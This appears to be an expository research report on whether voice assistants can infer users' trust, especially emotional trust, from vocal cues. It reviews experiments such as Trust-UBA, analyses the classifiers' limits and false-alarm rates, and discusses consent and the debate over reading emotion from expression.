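# Sensing Users' Emotional Trust from Their Voices: Consent, Inference Limits and Use in AI Assistants

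## Sensing trust from a voice: the idea and its terms

Trust sensing from speech is the attempt to estimate how much a person trusts a system, usually a voice assistant, from the way they talk to it. The estimate is based on vocal cues, which are measurable features of how someone speaks, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pausing. The aim is to let the assistant change its behaviour during the conversation.

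Suppose a spoken assistant answers tax questions and is right about deductions 80% of the time. A user asks whether a certain payment is deductible, the assistant says it is, and the user replies "Okay, good" slowly, after a long pause and in a flat voice. The words express agreement, but most listeners would suspect doubt. An assistant that also uses the sound of the voice could explain the rule behind its answer, say that it gets about one in five such questions wrong, repeat the answer in a warmer voice, or suggest an accountant. An assistant that works only from the transcript would wait for the next question.

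### From audio to changed behaviour

Sensing trust from a voice takes five steps. The microphone captures audio. Software measures the vocal cues in it. A statistical model turns the cues into a trust estimate, meaning a score or label for the user's trust at that moment. The dialogue manager, the part of the software that selects the assistant's next move, uses the estimate to choose a response. Finally, the system keeps some record, which may be the recording, the measurements or the estimate.

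In *Trust-UBA*, Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2020) proposed this loop for voice assistants, in which the system detects cues of distrust and the dialogue manager then acts to regain the user's trust. A follow-up, *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech* (Gauder, Pepino and colleagues, 2021), gave apologising and explaining a decision as examples of such acts. The researchers chose their cues by analogy with how people talk to infants, non-native speakers or computers that make mistakes. Speakers in these situations tend to slow down, pause more often and for longer, vary their pitch more and over-pronounce their vowels, and the researchers expected people to talk similarly to an unreliable assistant. For the tax user, detecting these cues would mean counting syllables per second and timing the silence before "okay".

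The third step is harder because nobody can record trust directly. Developers need a proxy label, something easy to record that stands in for trust. Gauder and colleagues had volunteers talk to a reliable assistant and an unreliable one, then trained a model to tell from the speech which one a person was using. Its accuracy reached up to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers state explicitly that the model detects a proxy, the assistant's reliability, rather than mistrust itself. A tax assistant built the same way might log "trust: low", even though its model had learned only to distinguish two experimental conditions.

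A study that didn't use voice provides evidence for the fourth step, adapting to the user's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each problem. When the rating was low, the assistant added an explanation supporting its advice. When the rating was high, it added reasons why the advice might be wrong or, in another experiment, forced a pause. These measures reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. So adapting to trust can help when the estimate is good, as it was here because participants reported their own trust.

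People differ in their ordinary speed and pitch, so a slow "okay" means little until the system has something to compare it with. Gauder and colleagues compared each person's speaking rate with one assistant to the same person's rate with the other. A commercial assistant would need a similar reference, called a voice baseline, which is a stored record of how one person normally speaks. Better estimates are therefore likely to require storing more data about the user's voice, and keeping it longer.

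### Separate detectors and speech-native models

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which a speech recogniser turns audio into text and a language model processes the text. The speaker's tone is lost in transcription. To give the language model information about tone, a developer can run a separate emotion detector alongside the recogniser and pass its label to the model. A speech-native model takes in audio directly, so tone can affect its replies without a separate detector.

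Such models are on the market. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* for developers describes an "affective dialog" setting that lets Gemini adapt its response style to the speaker's expression and tone. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents GPT-Realtime-2 as better able to adjust its tone, for instance by speaking "empathetically when a user is frustrated".

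A separate detector produces a trust estimate that an engineer can read, log, correct or delete, and that a user could in principle ask to see. A speech-native model may respond to a doubtful "okay" with a softer reply without any component having output the label "low trust", and it has no separate detector to switch off.

These models currently do little with tone. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) produced four synthetic spoken versions of each of 353 tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to label the tone. When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. Human listeners who judged excerpts of these clips and of neutral ones were right 65.3% of the time, so the cue was faint but audible.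 Seven of the eight models had no trouble recognising strongly acted anger.

The researchers could also examine the internal audio representations of two of the models, whose weights are public. A simple classifier trained on these representations picked the frustrated clip out of a matched pair 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time the models began to answer, its accuracy had dropped to 61% and 54%. The representations therefore contain some information about tone, but most of that information is lost before it can affect the reply.

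Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hear2Act*, studied a situation much like the tax user's. A simulated customer has needs they have not mentioned, such as a preference for flying by day, and responds to an unsuitable suggestion with a hesitant "That could work..." A good assistant would notice the hesitation and ask about it. Two speech-native models reached the best option in 14.3% of dialogues with only the transcript and 15.1% with the audio as well. Giving them text labels from two off-the-shelf emotion detectors raised success to 29.0% and 32.5%. The best realistic result, 39.6%, came when the model first had to write down whether the customer's need still seemed unresolved and then used that note to choose what to do. Replacing the model's guess with the true answer raised this to 40.5%.

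These results call for caution because the customers and their voices were synthetic and both models were small and fairly old. Liu and colleagues also cannot tell how much of the gain came from the sound and how much from the extra step of reasoning. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, was also tested in the frustration study, where it never labelled the mildly frustrated voice as frustrated when the wording was neutral. In *Hear2Act*, it correctly judged whether the customer was satisfied in 85% of clips. The tasks differed, but the cue was also stronger in *Hear2Act*, where people judged 92% of the clips correctly.

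For the tax assistant, this suggests that a speech-native model would probably miss slight doubt and might recognise plain hesitation without acting on it. The remedy that worked was to have the model put its inference into words, which again produces an explicit estimate that the company can store. Training may offer another remedy. *ParaBridge* (2026) trained a speech model to use non-lexical cues in open conversation without special prompting, although the training covered children's voices and the presence of a child, not doubt.

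### Emotional trust, cognitive trust and reliance

"Trust" covers two attitudes that usually go together. Cognitive trust is a judgement that something is competent and dependable. Emotional trust, also called affective trust, is feeling secure and comfortable relying on it.

The distinction comes from research on people. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals about their colleagues. Cognition-based trust rested on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, and affect-based trust on mutual care and concern. McAllister expected cognition-based trust to come first, since people seldom invest emotionally in someone who lets them down, but argued that well-established affect-based trust can persist even when the evidence that gave rise to it no longer holds.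 According to a summary on Psych Safety's page about McAllister's article, a review by Legood and colleagues (2023) concluded that these definitions and scales do not adequately separate the two kinds of trust, and advised researchers studying affect-based trust not to use them.

Mutual care is an odd thing to require of tax software. *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) applied the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust to recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. For shoppers who would let the agent decide on their behalf, emotional trust fully mediated the effect of cognitive trust, meaning that believing the agent was competent made them more willing to delegate only to the extent that it made them feel secure. For shoppers who would use the agent as an aid and choose for themselves,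 the belief also had a direct effect. A tax assistant can be used in both ways. Users take its advice when they ask whether a payment is deductible, and they delegate when they let it complete and file the return. These findings suggest that feelings should matter more when users delegate.

Either attitude can be stronger than the other. Someone who has used the assistant happily for years may learn that it gets a fifth of deduction questions wrong, think less of it, and still feel completely at ease. Another user may consider 80% accuracy quite good but feel uneasy because a mistake could lead to a penalty.

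Reliance is what a person does with an assistant's answer, whether they accept it, check it or ignore it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on trust in AI still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, which is a behaviour and also depends on time, effort, workload and confidence in one's own ability. For example, a user who doubts an answer about a tax deduction may claim it anyway because the deadline is midnight, while a user who believes the answer may still ring an accountant they have already paid.

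A doubtful voice is therefore at best evidence of an attitude, and a poor guide to what the user will do next. It is also unclear which attitude it indicates. Gauder and colleagues tried to induce trust or distrust in the assistant's abilities and left its perceived benevolence and integrity for later work. Trust in an assistant's abilities is much closer to cognitive trust than to emotional trust, so a company that wanted to sense whether users feel secure with its assistant could not assume that the 76% figure would apply.

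### Trust calibration

An assistant that responds to trust needs some idea of how much trust would be right. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Calibrating a user's trust means raising or lowering it to match how reliable the assistant is.

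A person's trust can match an assistant's capability on average but not in particular cases, so Lee and See add a second measure, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose two thirds of the deduction questions are routine, and the assistant gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the harder ones. Overall it is right 80% of the time. A user who treats every answer as 80% likely to be correct is well calibrated overall, but trusts the routine answers too little and the hard ones far too much.

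Miscalibrated trust does harm when it leads users to accept an AI's wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject its right ones (under-reliance). Srinivasan and Thomason measured both among doctors who received diagnoses from a simulated AI, in cases where the doctor had initially disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

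To calibrate a user's trust rather than just win it, an assistant needs to estimate both how much the user trusts its answer and how likely that answer is to be correct. It can't get the second estimate from the user's voice. Suppose the tax user sounds doubtful after half of the assistant's answers, whether or not they are right. Out of 100 answers, the user sounds doubtful about 50, and 40 of those are correct. An assistant that reassures the user whenever they sound doubtful will push them towards a right answer 40 times and a wrong one 10 times. Another 10 wrong answers will pass without comment because the user sounded content.

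### Three questions about the tax assistant

The user spoke to the assistant to ask about a payment, and the audio also captured their hesitation. Whether the company may infer the user's trust from that hesitation depends on how sound the inference would be and on what else the slow reply might reveal, such as tiredness or worry about money.

Nothing in the conversation tells users that their tone has altered the reply. Developers control Google's "affective dialog" through a setting in their code. OpenAI requires developers to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but developers can comply without mentioning tone.

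Liu and colleagues would let an assistant use what it infers from a user's voice to ask a clarifying question, but not to override what the user explicitly says or settle a high-stakes decision without confirmation. On that view, the tax assistant could ask whether something about the answer seems wrong. It is more doubtful that it could also switch to a warmer voice, since warmth may make the user feel secure without telling them anything about the deduction. A user might well agree to let the assistant notice their hesitation and still object to it changing its voice in response.

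## What experiments show about hearing trust in speech

Most research on voice and trust examines which voices people find trustworthy. An assistant that senses trust must instead judge from a person's voice whether that person trusts the listener. Few experiments have tested this, and in 2021 Gauder and colleagues could cite only two earlier findings. Elkins and Derrick (2013) found that when people talked with a computer interviewer, changes in their pitch over time were related to how much they trusted it. Waber and colleagues (2015) found that in conversations between outgoing and incoming nurses, the emphasis in an outgoing nurse's speech was related to how much that nurse reported trusting colleagues. These findings suggest that speech carries some information about trust, but they don't show that software could identify a distrustful speaker from a recording.

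### Trust-UBA: one good assistant and one bad one

Gauder and colleagues built the Trust-UBA dataset in Buenos Aires to test whether software could detect trust in speech. Volunteers asked a voice assistant factual questions in Argentine Spanish and typed in the answers. Before one series of 18 questions, they were told that earlier users had rated the assistant 4.9 stars out of 5. Before another series, with what they believed was a different assistant, they were told the rating was 1.4 stars. Both assistants used the same synthetic voice.

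The answers matched the ratings. The 4.9-star assistant made no mistakes, while the 1.4-star assistant got 6 of its 12 difficult questions wrong. Its errors were meant to raise doubt without being absurd. For example, it said Madrid was 1,000 km from Barcelona, when the distance is 504 km. It never got an easy question wrong, because people in pilot tests who heard such mistakes became frustrated and decided the assistant was useless.

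The set-up changed how much people trusted the assistant's abilities. Most participants gave the 4.9-star assistant higher confidence ratings and adopted its answers as their own more often. This was true even for difficult questions that the assistant had answered correctly, so participants were not just reacting to errors they had spotted. Participants who rated the two assistants further apart also tended to show a larger gap in how often they adopted each one's answers (a correlation of 0.50). A minority showed no difference between the assistants or the opposite pattern.

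The researchers first tried to hear the difference themselves and found it extremely difficult, so they hired ten psychology researchers and practitioners. For each of the 50 people recorded in the laboratory, these listeners heard one clip from each series and chose the one addressed to the less trustworthy assistant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.116, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the choices were evenly split, two listeners would have picked the same clip about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

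That is too much agreement to be luck, so the listeners probably heard some difference. But their written explanations of their choices shared no clear theme, and their task was easier than an assistant's would be. They could compare two recordings of the same person, both taken from the last six questions of a series, where the researchers expected the difference to be greatest.

#### Where the 76% comes from

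The classifier did better than one might expect from the listeners' weak agreement. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2020) first reported the result, and Gauder and colleagues examined it further in 2021. The classifier used 16 measurements from each recording, covering speaking rate, pauses, pitch, loudness and vowel sounds. It was trained on all but one of the speakers and tested on the one left out, and this was repeated for every speaker.

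The analysis included only 19 of the 50 laboratory speakers. The assistant sometimes misheard a question and asked for it again, and people change how they talk to a machine that has misunderstood them. The researchers therefore discarded everything in a series after the first such failure and kept only speakers who still had at least 12 usable questions with each assistant. That left 38 series, two per speaker.

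The accuracy depended heavily on how much speech the classifier had and how the researchers adjusted the measurements:

| Adjustment | One question | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 58% |
| For the speaker | 53% | 66% |
| For the speaker and the question | 55% | 76% |

The headline figure of 76% represents 29 correct series out of 38. A rough 95% interval runs from 61% to 87%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the series coming in pairs from only 19 people. The result is probably better than guessing, but the estimate is imprecise.

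To adjust for the speaker, the researchers subtracted each person's own average from each measurement and divided the result by that person's usual variation. The average gave both series equal weight. Suppose someone speaks at 5.2 syllables per second to the good assistant and 4.8 to the bad one. Their average is 5.0, so one series counts as slightly fast and the other as slightly slow. In effect, the classifier picks which of two recordings of the same person sounds more trusting.

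A deployed assistant could not make this adjustment, because it would need speech from the same user already labeled as trusting and distrusting, and that labeling is what the classifier is meant to do. A stored voice baseline would supply an average but not the labels. If the tax user had doubted the assistant from their first conversation, the baseline would treat slow and hesitant speech as normal for them. Gauder and colleagues acknowledge that their design "does not correspond to a realistic use case". With no adjustment, the classifier got 22 of 38 series right, which is close to guessing.

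The classifier performed near chance on single questions, even after both adjustments. Each question lasted about five seconds on average, so a series of 12 to 18 contained roughly 60 to 90 seconds of speech. The tax user's "Okay, good" takes about a second. It is also a different kind of speech, because the classifier's recordings were of people asking questions, not reacting to answers.

Three measurements did as well as all 16 together: syllables per second including pauses, median pitch, and the rise or fall of pitch at the end. The participants who changed most spoke faster to the good assistant and, with one exception, at a higher pitch. The researchers expected this, but they had taken their cues from speech to listeners who have trouble understanding, which leaves another possible explanation. Someone who hears that an assistant is bad may slow down so that it understands the question,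 whatever they think of its answers. The tax assistant would need to respond quite differently to a user who fears being misheard than to one who doubts the advice.

#### The failed follow-up tests

Gauder and colleagues then tested the trained classifier on two more groups: 12 laboratory speakers with 6 to 11 usable questions per series, and 11 people who had recorded themselves at home. The classifier did no better than chance on either group, and training new models on these speakers did not help.

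The home recordings had problems. People used different microphones, some had background noise, and one participant left a whole night between the two series. But people also use voice assistants in these conditions, so an assistant would have to work in them. Pepino and colleagues had already failed to beat chance with home recordings in 2020.

The failure in the laboratory is harder to blame on poor sound. Having fewer questions was part of the problem, but the classifier kept some of its ability when the researchers cut the original 19 speakers' series to six questions. The two groups also rated the assistants differently. The original 19 rated the good one 0.84 points higher on a five-point scale, while the other 12 rated it only 0.07 points higher. If those 12 people trusted both assistants about equally, there was little difference in trust for the classifier to detect.

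On this reading, the failure is mildly encouraging. Among the original 19 people, the classifier was also more confident about those whose ratings differed more, with a correlation of 0.46. This is the best evidence in the study that it was responding to trust and not to some other difference between the series. But the correlation was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and came from only 19 people. Even if it is real, it implies that the method works mainly for users whose trust varies widely, and an assistant would not know in advance who they were.

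Later publications have not changed these findings. In the journal version, *Towards detecting the level of trust in the skills*, Gauder, Pepino and colleagues (2023) again report accuracy of up to 76%, but they now describe their aim as detecting the assistant's competence. The 2021 study had announced plans for a new dataset built around a game to keep participants engaged, but a short Spanish account from 2025, *Detección del nivel de confianza en las habilidades de un asistente virtual*, presents the same experiment and no new data.

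### Belief and suspicion between people

A much larger collection of speech suggests a different conclusion. *Believe It or Not* (Levitan and Hirschberg, 2022) used recordings of a lying game played in English. Two strangers, separated by a curtain, took turns interviewing each other with 24 biographical questions. The person answering lied on half of them. The interviewer marked each answer as true or false, winning a dollar when right and losing one when wrong.

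The researchers analysed the interviewer's first remark after each answer, a total of 8,009 remarks from 340 interviewers. They labelled a remark trusting if the interviewer had marked the answer true, and mistrusting otherwise. Whether the answer was actually true didn't affect the label. These data are closer to the tax user's "Okay, good" than anything in Trust-UBA because each remark is a reaction to an answer, and its label records what the speaker thought of that answer.

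Two of the 12 measurements differed significantly after Levitan and Hirschberg corrected for the number of tests. Trusting remarks were longer and quieter than mistrusting ones. Speaking rate tended to be higher in mistrusting remarks, but the difference was not significant after the correction. In Trust-UBA, by contrast, the participants who changed most spoke more slowly to the assistant they distrusted. The results for median pitch also did not match Trust-UBA's, since pitch showed no significant difference among interviewers as a whole.

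The conflict over speaking rate may be less direct than it looks, because the two studies measured it differently. Gauder and colleagues counted syllables per second. Levitan and Hirschberg estimated rate from the share of the recording in which the voice was sounding, which also depends on pauses and the mix of sounds. The interviewers were also speaking English to a person whose honesty they had to judge, while the Buenos Aires participants were speaking Spanish to a machine whose knowledge they had reason to doubt. Levitan and Hirschberg conclude that trusting speech may vary with language, culture, task, and whether the listener is a human or a machine. A developer therefore can't rely on one experiment to build an assistant that treats slow speech as a sign of doubt in every user.

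The reported differences are also far from enough for a working trust detector. The study compared averages, and with thousands of remarks, even a small average difference can be statistically significant while revealing little about any single remark. The length of a remark also depends partly on its words. An interviewer who believes an answer may say more about it, and an assistant could learn that from a transcript.

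#### Differences between speakers

Levitan and Hirschberg found that the cues differed by the interviewers' native language. Native English speakers accounted for the trend towards speaking faster when they mistrusted an answer. Native Mandarin speakers had a higher average pitch when they mistrusted an answer. They also generally spoke English more slowly, and the researchers suspect that fluency affected their speaking rate more than trust did.

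Among women, no cue was significant or close to it. Levitan and Hirschberg suggest that women as a group do not express trust in a consistent way. That may be right, but the study did not directly test whether women and men differed, and a cue that is significant only among men may be about as strong among women.

In Trust-UBA, women reported a larger gap in trust between the good and bad assistants than men did (0.74 points compared with 0.17), although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061). So Trust-UBA doesn't suggest that women's trust varies less, either. Together, the two studies raise the possibility that a detector would work worse for women even when their trust had changed as much as men's. A developer who reports a single accuracy figure for all users could miss this.

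Yu and Levitan (2024), in *Acoustic-Prosodic Cues to Trust and Mistrust in Spanish and English Dialogues*, looked for cues to trust shared by native speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentine Spanish, using conversations with both people and machines. Several cues were stable across the three groups, while others differed. The researchers also trained models to predict trust, both within a culture and from one culture to another.

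This result is more hopeful than the earlier ones, which conflicted, because a cue shared by three language groups is less likely to be an accident of one experiment. The effect of language is still hard to separate from other influences. The three languages are those of Trust-UBA and the lying game, and if the recordings came from those collections, only the Spanish speakers were addressing a machine. A difference between Spanish and English speakers could then be due to the language, the listener or the task.

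### Faces and voices with a robot

The strongest recent claim comes from robotics. Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, examined people's faces and voices over repeated sessions with a robot. The cues included pitch, speech rate and facial expressions. Alzahrani concludes that they can "reliably assess current trust states in real-time" and predict how trust will develop in later sessions. Alzahrani and four co-authors also presented work on faces and voices at a robotics conference in March 2025, under the title *What Do the Face and Voice Reveal?*

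The repeated sessions improve on Trust-UBA, where nearly everyone completed both series in one sitting. A person's trust in an assistant they use for months will change with experience, and the way they speak to it may change too. Alzahrani found that behaviour related to trust changed over repeated sessions, so a cue learned from a first session may not indicate the same thing later.

The claim needs some qualification for voice assistants, though. It concerns vocal and facial cues together, and an assistant on a telephone line or a smart speaker cannot see the user's face. Alzahrani's classifiers also distinguished between participants' decisions to trust or distrust the robot. Predicting these decisions is useful, but they are closer to reliance than to a feeling.

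Alzahrani's thesis also addresses overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data, such as the habits of particular people, and becomes less accurate on new data. The thesis applies regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit such details. This reduces the risk but can't replace a test on different people in a different setting. The Trust-UBA classifier passed a test on speakers left out of its training, then failed on the next two groups. Until Alzahrani's models have been similarly tested on voice alone, "reliably" is too strong a word for what they could do in an assistant.

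### How people sound when they talk to an AI

Some of what software detects in a user's voice may result simply from the user talking to a machine. Evidence on this comes from market research. In September 2026, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues) compared three ways of interviewing American homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewer questioned 139 people and asked follow-up questions, 154 people recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on a screen, and professional human interviewers spoke to 24. The AI interviewer worked only from transcripts, so participants' tone had no effect on its questions.

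Software scored how positive, energetic and assertive each participant sounded, on scales from 0 to 1. People scored higher on all three with a human interviewer than with an AI. The largest difference was in energy, where they averaged 0.52 with the human and 0.36 with the AI. Participants who recorded answers to questions on a screen averaged 0.35, so by this measure, talking to an AI that listened and followed up was no more emotionally engaging.

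Some of the gap between human and AI interviews may have other causes. The human-interviewed group was small, and the researchers recruited it separately. Its members had to book and attend a live session, which may have attracted more outgoing people. Differences in recording equipment could also have affected the scores. But the gap is large, and it suggests that a model trained on conversations between people could misread the flatter voice people use with machines as a lack of trust.

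The results on pausing are more directly relevant to sensing trust, and the comparison is stronger because Deng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the AI or the screen. Pauses took up 27% of the recordings with the AI and 20% with the screen. The researchers suggest that participants may have been hesitating, thinking more or adjusting to the AI. Yet the two groups reported almost identical comfort in speaking and recording their answers, averaging 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7.

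Deng and colleagues did not ask about trust, which is different from comfort with recording an answer. But pausing rose by about a third in their study with no loss of reported comfort, and pausing is one of the cues that Gauder and colleagues expected to find in speech to an unreliable assistant. The tax user's long pause before "Okay, good" could likewise come from thinking about the answer or from the awkward timing of talking to a machine.

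### Speech-native models

All of this work used measurements that researchers chose or models they trained for the purpose. A speech-native model might pick up combinations of words and sounds that these methods miss. Nobody appears to have tested whether a speech-native model can detect trust, so the closest evidence concerns frustration, hesitation, emotion and sarcasm.

*When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) examines what models that accept audio rely on when they judge sarcasm. The researchers varied the words and sound available to the models, compared the errors with 66 acoustic measurements, and then altered the speech itself. They traced a shift in false positives (sincere remarks labelled sarcastic) to particular acoustic patterns. A model can therefore respond to tone and still interpret it wrongly. The paper also describes work by Corrêa and colleagues (2026) on recognising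 emotion in speech, in which models relied on the words unless they had special training to reason about the sound.

These findings fit the frustration study by Luo and colleagues, where models rarely detected mild frustration in a voice saying neutral words. Trust is likely to be even harder to detect. People can recognise sarcasm from tone alone, but the ten experts in Buenos Aires barely agreed about trust. A developer would also have trouble finding training examples, because listeners can't reliably label trust by ear.

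A slow voice is ambiguous even within this small group of studies. *When Models Hear What They Expect* reviews research showing that slower speech is one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages. The tax user's slow "Okay, good" might therefore be doubtful or sarcastic, and a model would need the rest of the conversation to tell which.

### Whether anyone has detected emotional trust

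No published experiment appears to have detected emotional trust in an assistant from the user's voice. The Buenos Aires experiment was about trust in an assistant's skills. The lying game recorded whether an interviewer believed a stranger. Alzahrani's work concerned something closer to reliance. Deng and colleagues measured how emotional people sounded but did not ask whether they trusted the interviewer. The nurses' trust in their colleagues may well have included feelings of security, but it was trust between coworkers.

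Researchers who study robots have begun to predict cognitive and affective trust separately, using physiological signals and gaze. Physical measurements are common in this field. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (2025), for example, models trust in a robot partner from the signals named in its title, without using the voice. Predicting emotional trust with a heart-rate sensor or an eye tracker would show that it has measurable signs, but not that a microphone could pick them up.

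A convincing test for voice assistants would have to separate feeling secure from believing that the assistant is competent. Participants could use two equally accurate assistants, one of which made them uneasy for another reason, such as being vague about who would see their tax records. They would rate how secure they felt and how competent each assistant seemed. The researchers would then check whether participants' voices predicted how secure they felt, among those who thought the assistant equally competent. They would also need to rule out general mood, since a user who sounds anxious on the phone to a tax assistant may be anxious about their taxes rather than the assistant.

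Trust-UBA contains some of the data needed for a first attempt. After each series, participants rated how uneasy, nervous, fearful and frustrated they had felt, and how much they trusted the assistant. Gauder and colleagues predicted which assistant a person was using rather than these ratings, partly because people use rating scales so differently. Reanalysing the recordings would also be difficult because the assistant most likely to make people uneasy also gave wrong answers. Any unease in their voices would be hard to tell apart from a sound judgement that the assistant was bad at its job.

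## What an assistant may infer from a vocal cue

The tax user said "Okay, good" slowly, after a long pause. A system can log "trust: low" from that reply only if four conditions hold. The system must have measured the cue correctly, and the reply must have been slow for this particular user. The slowness must have come from distrust rather than tiredness, a cold, a noisy room or the user's doubts about their own understanding. Finally, the user must distrust the assistant, not the tax rules or the company behind the software.

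An error at any step invalidates the conclusion. If each of the four steps held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Testing each step

Voice measurement often fails outside the laboratory. For *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany read short sentences aloud into their own phones in the evening. Software on the phone measured the sound and then deleted the recording. Participants could skip the task if they were somewhere noisy, but the researchers still discarded 12% of the 11,217 recordings. Of these, 232 probably contained no speech, and in another 1,108 noise was at least as strong as the tone of the voice.

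The same study shows why a system needs to know how a user normally speaks. Differences between people accounted for 67% of the variation in loudness and 33% of the variation in the number of voiced stretches per second, a rough measure of speaking rate. Some of this may reflect differences between phones, since participants used their own. Without a baseline for the user's voice, much of what a system measures is who is talking and on what device. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, which followed students through a phone app, also supports using a baseline. It found that speech and psychological states were linked mostly within individuals, meaning that a student's speech shifted as their own state changed.

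Ruling out other causes is harder. Speech in the student study varied with stress and self-regard as well as mood, so a user who feels stupid about taxes may sound different without doubting the assistant. Students also produced fewer utterances per minute on days when they felt good, so a user who says little may be suspicious or in a good mood.

The last step is to infer what the distrust is about. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes several tasks that people often confuse: inferring what a speaker feels, what a listener thinks the speaker feels, what the speaker is trying to convey, and how the speaker feels about a particular target, such as a product. Estimating trust in an assistant requires knowing the target, and speaking rate and pitch don't identify it. The user might sound equally doubtful about the assistant's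 answer, the tax authority's likely reaction, or what the company will do with the records. The preceding conversation may narrow this down, and asking the user would too.

### False alarms when distrust is rare

Even if all four steps worked well enough for a detector to be right 76% of the time, the best figure from the Buenos Aires experiments, the chance that a flagged user distrusts the assistant would still depend on how many users distrust it to begin with. Suppose 10% of 1,000 users distrust the assistant, and the detector is right 76% of the time both for them and for the rest.

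| | Flagged as distrustful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust the assistant | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Trust the assistant | 216 | 684 | 900 |
| Total | 292 | 708 | 1,000 |

Only 76 of the 292 flagged users, or 26%, distrust the assistant. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(distrust | flag) = (0.76 × 0.10) / (0.76 × 0.10 + 0.24 × 0.90) ≈ 0.26

If 10% of users are distrustful, a detector of distrust that is right less than 90% of the time will raise more false alarms than correct flags, because there are nine trusting users for every distrustful one. It would have to be right about 99% of the time for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

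This calculation overstates the detector's performance. The 76% depended on whole series of questions and an adjustment that no deployed assistant could make, and it measured success at telling two assistants apart rather than detecting distrust. At the classifier's 55% for single questions, only 12% of flagged users would distrust the assistant, barely better than picking users at random.

The example also assumes one judgement per user. If its errors were independent, an assistant that scored every reply would wrongly flag 94% of trusting users at least once in ten replies. Errors probably aren't independent, since the same voice is likely to cause the same mistake. The assistant would then wrongly flag fewer users, but it would flag those users repeatedly.

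A flag raises the probability of distrust from 10% to 26%. That may be enough to justify asking whether the answer was clear, but it isn't enough to treat the user as someone who distrusts the assistant. The 10% is only an assumption. After a run of obvious mistakes, half the users might distrust the assistant, and then 76% of the flags would be correct. A company therefore can't interpret its detector's flags until it has used another method, such as asking a sample of users, to find out how common distrust is.

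### The dispute over reading emotion from expression

Psychologists have long debated similar inferences from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls the step from a visible sign to a hidden state a "reverse inference" and sets four tests for it. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must usually scowl when angry (reliability) and seldom scowl otherwise (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies and populations (generalizability). There must also be good evidence that the scowling person is angry (validity), which studies almost never examine.

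In their review, Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. Barrett estimates that people scowl in about 25% of episodes of anger (quoted in Waisman Center, 2019). They also scowl when concentrating. Barrett and colleagues conclude that commercial software detects facial movements, which its makers wrongly call emotions.

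Defenders of emotion recognition think this tests too simple a theory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a page introducing the journal issue, summarises an accompanying article by Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner. They argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation. Research limited to six emotions and to faces inevitably missed most of this, they say, but large-scale statistical modelling can map it. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* shows how much such maps depend on method, reporting a criticism by Barrett and others that Cowen and Keltner's statistical technique favours the emotion categories the researchers listed in advance.

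The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that expression depends on context. Barrett and colleagues allow that facial movements might become diagnostic if researchers measured them in enough detail, along with the situation, the person's history and what had just happened. Whether stable categories would emerge from such data is still an open question, and an assistant that hears one short reply has very little of this data.

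Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to voices. Juslin (2013), in *What does music express?*, cites evidence that people recognise basic emotions in the voice across cultures, including traditional ones, and hear them as distinct categories. But *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* points out that most studies of vocal emotion used portrayals, and that evidence for the predicted patterns in spontaneous speech is scarce and partly conflicting. The tax user isn't trying to convey anything by pausing, unlike an actor asked to sound afraid.

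Neither side's evidence gives much support to a trust detector. Trust in a tax assistant is an attitude, and a user can hold it without feeling anything in particular when saying "okay". Even some emotions appear to lack a distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, and argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on the advantages and disadvantages of showing it to others over evolutionary history.

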